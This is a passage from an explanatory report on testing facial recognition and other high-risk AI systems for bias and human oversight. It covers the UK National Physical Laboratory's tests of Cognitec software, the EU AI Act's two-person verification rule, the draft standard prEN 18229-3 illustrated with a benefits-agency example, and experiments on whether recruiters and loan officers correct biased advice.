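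With a watchlist of 178,000 faces and the default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of about 4,000 passes and raised a false alert on 0.3%. Real watchlists are much shorter, so NPL scaled the false-alert rate to a watchlist of 10,000 faces, which gives 0.3% × 10,000 / 178,000 = 0.017%, or one passer-by in 6,000. On a day with 35,000 passers-by, as at one of the London deployments, that means about six false alerts.

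False alerts were unevenly spread across ethnic groups at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.56, the software mistook 22 of 111 Black volunteers for someone else at least once, compared with 8 of 98 Asian and 3 of 170 White volunteers. At 0.60, it misidentified six or seven people, depending on the settings, too few to compare groups. At 0.64, it made no false matches.

At a threshold of 0.60, the system missed White volunteers on 11% of passes, Asian volunteers on 9% and Black volunteers on 14%. It missed women on 13% and men on 10%. The miss rate was 16% for people under 21 and 7% for those over 42, but most of the youngest volunteers were cadets who came on the most crowded day, when taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones.

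NPL concluded that the system was equitable by sex and ethnicity at a threshold of 0.60. It treated any difference that was not statistically significant as equitable, which is the mistake described in the Amsterdam case. The software missed Black women on 17% of passes and everyone else on 10% (p = 0.051). The true gap could plausibly be from zero to about 14 percentage points, so the test gives little assurance that it is small.

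### The database test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reused photographs of 401 volunteers to test Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the software behind the national database search. The test included 3,513 searches for people in a database of about 180,000 faces and 3,914 searches for people not in it. With no threshold on the match score, the right person ranked first in all but three of the 3,513 searches for people in the database.

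Thresholds showed much larger differences. (Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so 0.80 here does not mean what it would in the live test.)

| | False positives at 0.80 | False negatives at 0.80 | False negatives at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Women | 3.8% | 1.1% | 7.1% |
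| Men | 1.5% | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| Age 12–20 | 3.3% | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| Age 21–29 | 5.2% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| Age 30–41 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Age 42 and over | 0.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives in any group. The most important result is that at 0.80, almost all the false positives among Black volunteers were for women. The average for Black volunteers doesn't show this.

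The estimate for Black women comes from only 60 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%. NPL calculated the interval from the variation between people. If it had treated each woman's ten or so searches as independent, the interval would have been half as wide. A provider could easily overstate its evidence this way.

### What a higher threshold does to the gaps

Raising the threshold removes false matches and misses more true ones. Its effect on fairness depends on the measure, as the false positive rates for Black and White women show:

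| Threshold | Black women | White women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 points | 5 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 points | 12 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 points | 99 |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 points | – |

Between 0.70 and 0.80, the difference shrinks while the ratio grows. The stricter setting makes the system 20 times more unequal by the ratio but removes most of the inequality by the difference, so a critic and a supplier can truthfully report opposite effects. The difference better indicates how many people the errors affect. The ratio of 99 is also very uncertain, because the rate for White women probably reflects a single false match.

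At a threshold of 0.80, the software misses about 1% of both the Black and the Asian people who are in the database. At 0.90, it misses 13% of the Black people and 2% of the Asian people. When it misses someone, the police lose a lead or fail to identify a missing person. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise, with false positives in 0.2% of searches and misses in 2.6%.

The real database holds about 19 million images, far more than the test database, and isn't evenly balanced as the test database was. Mansfield describes how to adjust for this by scaling each group separately. In the arrest figures NPL quotes, about 1% of people arrested were Black women and 13% were White women. If the database has the same mix, it holds around six times as many images of Black women as the test database did and 84 times as many of White women. If most false matches are also between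 people in the same group, a search at 0.80 for a woman who isn't in the database would return about 0.6 false candidates on average if she is Black and 0.08 if she is White. This rough estimate suggests that false matches are far more common for both groups in the real database than in the test, and that the ratio between the groups is much lower.

Each group's share of false candidates also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates when NPL weighted the searches equally across groups, but 9% when it weighted them by arrests.

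### What police and government did

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

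Those percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. On NPL's clear photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only 8% of true matches, which would mean most of the lost leads were false. But blurred camera footage can lower the scores of true matches too, so the police may have lost many correct leads. They could have checked by running photographs from solved cases at both thresholds.

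The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold in use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In NPL's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieve this. If the Home Office based its figure on those results, the police were using a threshold at which the false positive rate for Black women was about 10% or higher. The Home Office described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

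The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only the week before publication, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO later audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Essex Police had already paused live facial recognition over possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

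The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. In tests, it found everyone and made no false matches in any group across a wide range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. This is a much better result than Cognitec's, but it doesn't justify the claim in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that tests have proven the algorithm to be "without bias". NPL used the same volunteers, and finding no false matches among 60 Black women is compatible with as many as 5% of Black women being prone to them.

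Forces can start using the replacement in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias. In the same announcement, on 4 November 2026, the government promised compulsory independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog that could seek court injunctions against forces.

### Comparison with the American tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests many more algorithms on many more faces. In its 2019 report on demographic effects, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. These rates were usually higher for women than for men, and higher for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did not have high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests the training data matter.

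Large ratios persist in newer systems. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face comparison software vendor CaraComp, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists. The best-performing system as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. How serious this is also depends on the underlying rates and the number of faces searched. If the men's rate were one in 10 million comparisons, the women's would be about one in 28,000. A search of 10 million faces from the person's own group would then yield one false match for a man and 358 for a woman, but a search of 1,000 would rarely yield any for either.

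The British results for Cognitec also come from old software. Version 5.5 dates from 2020, and NIST has since measured improvements in later versions, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NPL was right to test the version the police used. A provider could not cite NIST's results for a newer version as evidence about an older one still in use.

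### Designing a test

Using volunteers lets a tester check whether each match is correct. NPL knew which volunteers were walking past the camera and which photographs showed them. It ignored matches between ordinary passers-by and the custody photographs because it could not tell which were correct. Volunteers can also consent, and a provider can recruit equal numbers from each group.

However, NPL's photographs were much better than those police submit. They had about 200 pixels between the eyes and mostly showed the whole face in focus, while inspectors found that some police users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. A provider should therefore also photograph its volunteers with typical security cameras, at night and from above, or degrade the existing photographs in graded steps, as in the tumour case.

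Images from real investigations have realistic quality, but the identity of the person pictured is uncertain. If the provider treats convictions as proof of identity, the test leaves out everyone the software missed, and the false negative rate will look too low. A sensible design measures error rates on photographs of volunteers and uses real images to check that those photographs are realistic.

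Several photographs of one person do not count as separate trials. To show that fewer than 1% of a group are prone to false matches, a provider needs to test about 300 people from that group and find no false matches. NPL's test had between 45 and 86 people in each combination of sex and ethnicity. NPL left people of mixed ethnicity out of the group comparisons, so its results provide little evidence about error rates for them.

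The provider should also check whether any volunteers are already in the database. NPL looked into six suspiciously high scores in the live test and removed four people's photographs, because correct matches to them would otherwise have counted as false ones.

The test should report results at the threshold the deployer will use and at several thresholds above and below it. A supplier's default threshold may not suit the size of the database or the purpose of the search. If the deployer later changes the threshold, the declared error rates no longer apply, so the provider should either prevent changes or log every one.

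### The two-person rule in Article 14(5)

Under Article 14(5), the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The provider has to build this requirement into the system or specify measures for the deployer to meet it. Recital 73 allows one of the two to be the system's operator and indicates that automatic logging of both checks can be enough.

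The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is much easier to justify for live alerts, when an officer may have only seconds before a suspect disappears into the crowd, than for a database search in an investigation that lasts weeks. Where the exception applies, police must still follow the rest of Article 14, and Article 26(10) prohibits them from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a retrospective match.

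British police already use a two-person check. A trained operator reviews the candidates and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and considers the other evidence. The Home Office relies on these checks to keep the algorithm's bias out of investigations. NPL's tests did not include human review, so they provide no evidence that the checks do this. If reviewers reject 90% of false candidates in every group, there will be far fewer mistakes, but the ratio between groups will stay the same.

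The police inspectorate's report of November 2026 gives reason to doubt the second check. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match.

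### How well people check faces

People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, and candidate lists make the task harder because the software selects lookalikes. White, Dunn and colleagues (*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, 2015) gave students candidate lists from a passport system, and the students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

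A second opinion is also not fully independent of the first. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Seeing an earlier verdict shifted their ratings towards it, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. The British investigator also knows the earlier verdict, since the operator passes on only confirmed matches.

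The effect on errors can be large:

joint error rate = first reviewer's error rate × chance that the second repeats the error

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false candidates. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1%. If the second reviewer repeats 60% of the first's mistakes, both will confirm 6%, so the second check catches only 40% of the first reviewer's mistakes instead of 90%.

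A provider can measure how often both reviewers make the same mistake by mixing volunteers' photographs, for which it knows the correct answers, into the reviewers' normal work. Some shared mistakes are unavoidable because a close lookalike can fool anyone. To find out how many happen because the first reviewer's verdict influenced the second reviewer, the provider can hide that verdict from half of the second reviewers and compare the results.

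### The draft standard

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has five clauses on these systems, according to the table of contents that DIN published in August 2026. Their headings suggest what a provider will have to demonstrate. The tests in the right-hand column are suggestions, not the draft's requirements:

| Clause | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs | Try to obtain or export a match before both people have confirmed it |
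| Review process and interface requirements | Check that reviewers see both images at full quality and can easily reject every candidate |
| Manual reviewer independence mechanisms | Check whether the second reviewer can see the first verdict, the score or the ranking |
| Documentation requirements | Reconstruct a past decision from the records alone |
| Manual reviewer competency requirements | Test reviewers on pairs with known answers and report errors by group |

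The clause on independence could matter most, because Article 14(5) requires separate checks but leaves open whether the second person may know the first person's conclusion.

Article 12(3) requires the system to log at least when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which images led to a match and who verified the result. An auditor would also want the threshold, the full candidate list, both reviewers' verdicts with times, and what the police did next. Rejected matches should stay in the log, since without them nobody can calculate how often reviewers disagree with the software or with each other.

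Public deployment logs can supplement this. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a UK government table, gives the watchlist size, threshold, number of faces scanned and number of incorrect alerts for each deployment. During three days at Holyhead, the system scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts. This is weak evidence of accuracy because it is compatible with a false alert rate of up to about one in 700. The table also does not break down the faces by group.

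## The draft European standard on human oversight: turning Article 14 into functions that can be tested

Most high-risk systems have no equivalent of the two-person check for biometric identification, so their providers have to work out for themselves how people will oversee the systems. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, would give providers a method. DIN published the German edition on 7 August 2026 and collected comments until 7 October. The formal vote and the Commission's review are still to come.

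The draft may still appear under an older number, EN 18229-1. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (February 2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, still used that number for a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. According to the standards catalogue iTeh, Part 1 now covers only logging.

DIN sells the roughly 30-page draft from €105.20 but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings show which steps the standard covers, but not how strict its requirements are.

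An international guide on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, was open for comment until February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). Following it may not be enough to meet Article 14. The European Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, as a way to meet Article 17, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's.

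### From a risk to a type of oversight

The headings that DIN published imply a design sequence:

1. List the scenarios in which the system could cause harm.
2. Work out how much time people have to react in each scenario.
3. Choose retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention or continuous monitoring.
4. Give the overseers functions to disregard, override and reverse the output, and to bring the system to a safe state.
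5. Specify what the deployer has to do.

Suppose a software firm sells a benefits agency a system that checks housing benefit every night against data on income and addresses. The system can send people requests for documents and recommend that the agency suspend a benefit. It would very probably be high-risk under Annex III. All its numbers here are invented. The first three steps might give:

| What could go wrong | Time to react | Type of oversight |
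|---|---|---|
| The system requests documents that someone does not need to provide | Four weeks, until the reply is due | Retrospective review: staff check a sample every week |
| The system recommends suspending the benefit of someone still entitled to it | Two working days, until the agency sends its payment file to the bank | Alert-triggered intervention: a caseworker decides each case |
| A faulty data feed makes the system misjudge thousands of people in one night | Minutes | Continuous monitoring, with automatic limits |

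People can prevent the harm only if:

time to notice + time in the queue + time to decide + time for the decision to take effect < time until the harm

An alert for a recommended suspension appears at once and waits up to 8 working hours for review. The decision then takes 6 minutes to make and 2 hours to reach the payment software. At most, this takes just over 10 of the 16 working hours available.

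The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, written for EU institutions in May 2026, includes measuring the average reaction time. The average can be short even when some responses come too late. If caseworkers handle 95 of 100 alerts in 1 hour each and the other five in 40 hours each, the average is about 3 hours, but five people may have lost their benefit. The agency should also record the share of alerts handled before the deadline.

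For retrospective review, the EDPS suggests a defined sampling rate and gives 10% as an example. A fixed percentage works badly at low volumes. If the system sends 5,000 requests a week and 4% are wrong, a 10% sample of 500 estimates the error rate to within about 2 points. If it sends 100 a week, the sample is ten requests, and two times in three it will contain no errors.

Alert-triggered intervention has a different weakness. Caseworkers see only the people the system flags, so they would never learn of someone who receives too little because the system missed a fall in income. AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select. Adding 50 a day would take the agency 5 hours. The random cases would also stop caseworkers from assuming that every file is suspicious.

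### How many people the alerts require

If the system produces 2,000 alerts a day and each takes 6 minutes to review, the reviews take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working 8 hours each. That assumes nobody takes a break, attends a meeting or falls ill. If each caseworker has 6 hours a day for reviews, the agency needs 34 caseworkers at work, and if 15% are absent on a typical day, it has to employ 40.

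Suppose the agency has only 10 reviewers. If they spend 6 minutes on each alert, they clear 600 a day and the backlog grows by 1,400. If they clear every alert, they have less than 2 minutes for each. The second outcome is more dangerous because the agency's figures will show that staff reviewed every case on time.

The provider should also have evidence for the 6 minutes. It can give caseworkers test files with known errors, vary the time they have and see how short it can get before they miss more of them. The AP warns that no amount of time is right for every decision, so a provider can't copy the number from another system.

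If the agency cannot hire enough people, the provider can merge repeated alerts about the same person or raise the alert threshold, which means missing more cases. The provider should also check how often the system is wrong. If caseworkers have to reject 1,600 of the 2,000 recommendations, hiring more caseworkers will not fix the system's errors. The EDPS considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm badly designed, and says it should not go into operation until it is fixed.

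### When a person is too slow

The draft has a heading for situations in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The benefits system's nightly run could be one. If the system processes 300 cases a minute and an operator takes 10 minutes to notice a faulty data feed and stop the run, the operator is 3,000 cases too late. The provider has several options:

- *Slow the system down.* No suspension has to take effect at night, so the software can hold all of them until morning. In an office system, a short reaction time is usually a design choice. In a vehicle's emergency brake, it is not.
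- *Set limits in advance.* If the system recommends more than 2,500 suspensions in one night, the software holds the whole batch until a person releases it.
- *Make the effect reversible and review it afterwards.* This works for a payment that arrives a day late, but not if the delay has already led to an eviction.
- *Leave the action to people.* If none of the other measures reduces the risk enough, the system should not perform the action at all.

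An automatic limit is a form of human control, because people choose it beforehand, but it catches only the failures they thought of. The provider can test it by feeding in corrupted data, for example by entering annual incomes in the monthly income field. The provider should also test small faults, because one that wrongly flags 300 people would raise the total from 2,000 to 2,300 and stay under the limit.

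Assigning someone to watch a process they cannot stop in time adds no protection and may weaken their sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern how people felt, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people oversee a system.

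### Testing the four functions

Article 14(4) names ways of intervening but does not define them precisely. The draft has a heading for each of four functions. For the benefits system, they could work as follows:

| Function | What the caseworker can do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Leave the recommendation aside and decide from the file | Disregard test recommendations and check that no later step, such as next month's risk score, still uses them |
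| Override | Replace "suspend" with "continue" or with another amount | Check that the payment file contains the caseworker's decision and that the next nightly run does not undo it |
| Reverse | Undo a suspension that has already taken effect | Suspend a test account, reverse the decision, and time how long it takes for the money to arrive and for any debt or warning letter to be cancelled |
| Safe state | Stop all new suspensions | Stop the system halfway through a run and check that benefits still arrive and that staff can find every half-processed case |

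The safe state depends on what the system does. A robot is usually safe when it stands still, but if the benefits system stopped payments along with its checks, people might be unable to pay their rent. The safe state here is to keep making payments and stop suspending them. Some people will then receive money that the agency later reclaims, so the agency should agree to this safe state in advance.

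The tester should also find out what happens when nobody acts on an alert. If the system suspends a benefit after two days even though no caseworker has opened the alert, an understaffed agency will end up suspending benefits automatically, whatever is written in the system's manual. To test this, the tester can leave 20 alerts untouched until after the deadline and check that all 20 benefits continue.

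Software usually handles identical cases identically, so repeating one easy test many times proves little. The tester should vary the cases by including joint claims, recipients who have moved, two caseworkers editing the same file, and an override entered a minute before the payment file goes out.

*Testing for automation bias* has its own heading in the draft, although Article 14 only requires overseers to remain aware of the problem. The clause must be brief, because it shares a page with two others. One method, which is also in the EDPS checklist, is to plant errors in the normal work. Suppose the agency adds 200 wrong recommendations about fictitious people over a month and caseworkers reject 140. They catch 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The work costs 20 hours and nobody loses a benefit. (The experiments on recruiters and loan officers in the next section use more controlled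 methods.)

Each test needs a record that an outsider can follow. Thokozile Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 post on a Commission discussion site, points out that many organisations can show that someone overrode a system but not what that person saw at the time. The software has to save the displayed data, the score, the model version and the available options at the moment of the decision, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them six months later.

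### What the provider leaves to the deployer

The software firm can build an override button but cannot hire the agency's caseworkers. The draft has headings on the conditions for leaving a measure to the deployer, on limits to the remaining risk, and on notifications. For the benefits system, the instructions for use could require the agency to:

- assign no more than 60 alerts a day to each caseworker;
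- train caseworkers on real examples of the system's mistakes;
- name a person on every shift who may stop the system;
- tell the provider when caseworkers reject an unusual share of recommendations.

The provider should build whatever oversight measures it can into the system. For example, if the software will not open a 61st alert, the limit no longer depends on managers choosing to respect it.

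A provider could also abuse this division by assuming that the deployer's staff will catch every error and then declaring the remaining risk acceptable. The heading "Limitations on residual risk" suggests that the draft addresses this, but the Commission's criteria for reviewing standards may limit what the draft can require. The Commission told the Ombudsman that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. A test of the override button fits that criterion more easily than a requirement for 40 trained caseworkers, although oversight of the benefits system would fail without those caseworkers.

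### Conditions for effective oversight

An overseer can have all four functions and still be ineffective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that someone's oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: they can influence the system and its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the system, the situation and the consequences of intervening.
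- *Self-control*: they can direct their own actions and attention.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do what the role requires.

How much power and knowledge someone needs depends on the context. The conditions help diagnose failures of oversight because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Suppose a wrongful suspension goes through despite a caseworker's review. Perhaps the payment software ignored the caseworker's override, or the screen did not show that the address field was empty because the recipient's address is protected. It may have been the caseworker's 200th file of the day, or a manager may have set a savings target. More training would help only with the unexplained empty field, and only if the missing information were available.

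*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to advice for interface designers. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that making the work satisfying could encourage better intentions. The advice comes from workshops, which don't show whether it works, so it is best treated as a set of ideas to test.

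The EDPS and the AP turn similar conditions into practical advice:

| | EDPS | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Set a maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during oversight | Ask how long assessors have and whether they must meet a daily minimum |
| Attention | Plant errors, rotate staff and test their decisions without the system | Vary the presentation, add random cases and have staff decide some cases without the algorithm |
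| Information | Show confidence scores and the reasons for each decision | Give scores a context, and consider what assessors see first |
| Authority | Let staff stop the whole system without fear of reprisal | Check that staff overrule the algorithm when necessary and know how to |

The EDPS checklist is easier to audit because an auditor can simply check whether an agency has, for example, a workload limit. The AP's questions are better at exposing oversight that exists only on paper. In one of the AP's examples, a manager sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never received instructions on how to correct the system. An auditor who checked only whether the manager had authority would miss this problem.

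The EDPS wants the system to display its confidence level. The AP also sees some value in a reliability score, but warns that people cling to the first information they see and that a red risk score can imply guilt. The agency could ask caseworkers to record a first opinion before they see the recommendation. If that added 2 minutes to every alert, it would take another 67 hours a day. The agency might therefore do it for a random 5% of alerts, which would take just over 3 hours a day.

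The two documents also have different legal purposes. The EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of compliance. The AP's draft concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If a caseworker's review is a token gesture, the suspension may count as a solely automated decision. The GDPR already applies, so the benefits agency has a reason to get its oversight right before the AI Act's requirements take effect.

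### Who writes the standard

The experts who draft these standards in JTC 21 come from companies, consultancies, universities, public bodies and civil society. Critics object that private bodies are writing rules on fundamental rights behind closed doors and then selling them.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, took this complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. It had counted 143 committee members, 55% of them from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

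Both figures could be right if independent consultants were classified differently in each. Outsiders cannot check, because the survey is on a platform that requires a login. Even the Commission can see only which national standards body appointed each expert on that platform. The complaint about secrecy is therefore stronger than the complaint about industry dominance, which depends on disputed numbers.

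In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produce them. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that a 2016 court ruling requires it to monitor the process in detail. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission also funds groups that represent consumers, workers and small firms, and EU countries and the European Parliament can object to a standard after its citation.

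The Commission opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that build AI systems. This is a good reason not to apply the ban, but publishing whom the experts work for would not exclude anyone. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. That may be true of draft texts, which their members sell, but the argument is much less convincing for a list of participants.

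CEN and CENELEC replied, in an annex to the Commission's answer, that their rules keep working documents within the organisations involved but that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They also pointed to a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The enquiry on human oversight partly supports their reply, since the British Standards Institution let people read the draft and comment online. But readers of the finished draft cannot see which alternatives the committee rejected, such as a stricter limit on the risk that a provider may leave to the deployer.

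In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 that the court had not decided whether the same interest covers minutes and lists of participants.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to push those bodies to be more transparent and made several non-binding suggestions, which her office announced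 two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that technical standards can encourage good practice but cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and require a court's judgement. Publishing the minutes would not answer this deeper objection. In the benefits system, a test can show that a caseworker is able to reverse a suspension within two days, but not whether suspending a particular family's benefit over one missing document was proportionate. An agency that passed every test could still lose that case in court.

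## Experiments on recruiters and loan officers: do human overseers correct a biased system?

The tests in the previous section can show that a recruiter is able to overrule a biased system. Two large experiments, one European and one American, measured whether people do so. In both, the system's bias changed whom participants chose, although the European participants paid little attention to its advice and the American participants followed it closely.

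### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues give the full results in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Their earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describes the design in more detail.

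The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". To imitate work, each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To imitate borrowing, each received 100 points (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant would have done as an employee and as a borrower.

They then trained models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

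Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and loan officers received what the borrower had repaid. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The advice gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, so people using the generic model could see that it gave applicants a plus for being male. The researchers also warned them that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

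The researchers measured how often the professionals followed the advice, how gender and nationality affected their choices, and how much the professionals earned. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an early summary from the JRC, concluded that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

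Even so, a weak influence can add up if it always favours the same group. If a system preferred the man in every mixed pair and recruiters followed it 55% of the time, they would choose 45 women for every 55 men, a selection rate ratio of 0.82.

Without advice, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With advice from the fair models, the gender gap disappeared. With the generic models, choices shifted towards men and further towards Germans. The reversal in gender preference was clearest among male professionals. Gaudeul and colleagues sometimes describe the shift towards men as less discrimination against men and sometimes as new discrimination against women.

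The fair models did not remove the professionals' own biases. German professionals still favoured German applicants, and the preferences people stated beforehand affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

The professionals also rated the generic and fair models as equally fair, although the researchers had told them how each worked. Their estimates of how much they relied on the advice did not match their choices. A provider therefore can't use a questionnaire to show that overseers rely on its system to the right degree.

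Loan officers would have earned more by always following the advice. With the generic model, they got back 110 points on average and would have got 120. With the fair model, the figures were 107 and 115. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and had no separate test set. The extra 10 points were also worth only about €0.43, and guessing who is quick at sums is very different from a recruiter's normal work. In real hiring, recruiters may well follow advice more than 55% of the time.

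### What the professionals said

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each, and seven of them joined group workshops. Most were positive about using AI to process data but less willing to let it guide decisions. They thought they were better than a model at judging an applicant's particular situation and doubted that it could rate an interview.

When fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, participants generally sided with the employer. One German participant said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The discriminatory model was also the more profitable one to follow, so even an overseer who fully understood its bias could have had a reason to go along with it.

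Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The interviews can't show how common these views are, because the 13 participants had volunteered, but they suggest that a better interface would solve only part of the problem.

### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied CV screening with 528 people in the United States, recruited online, most of whom were not professional recruiters. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. All the candidates were men, and the CVs signalled race through names and membership of student and community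 groups.

Participants completed the first round without advice. They then saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied that of three real language models, or reversed it. Because participants had to choose three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always had to favour one group. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, the results were:

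| Recommendations | How often the system favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. Even people who called the recommendations poor were 45% less likely to favour White candidates for these jobs when the system recommended only candidates of other races.

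This is strong evidence that biased advice can change whom people choose, but weaker evidence that people accept bad advice. The four CVs in each round were equally good, so it was sensible for participants to use the system to break a tie. The discrimination appears only over many rounds, so a recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time may have no chance of noticing it.

### Why the results differ

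The JRC told its participants about the bias, while Wilson and colleagues told theirs that the study was about whether AI agreed with people and saved time. The JRC's applicants also differed in education, income and interview score, so the professionals had their own reasons to prefer one applicant over another.

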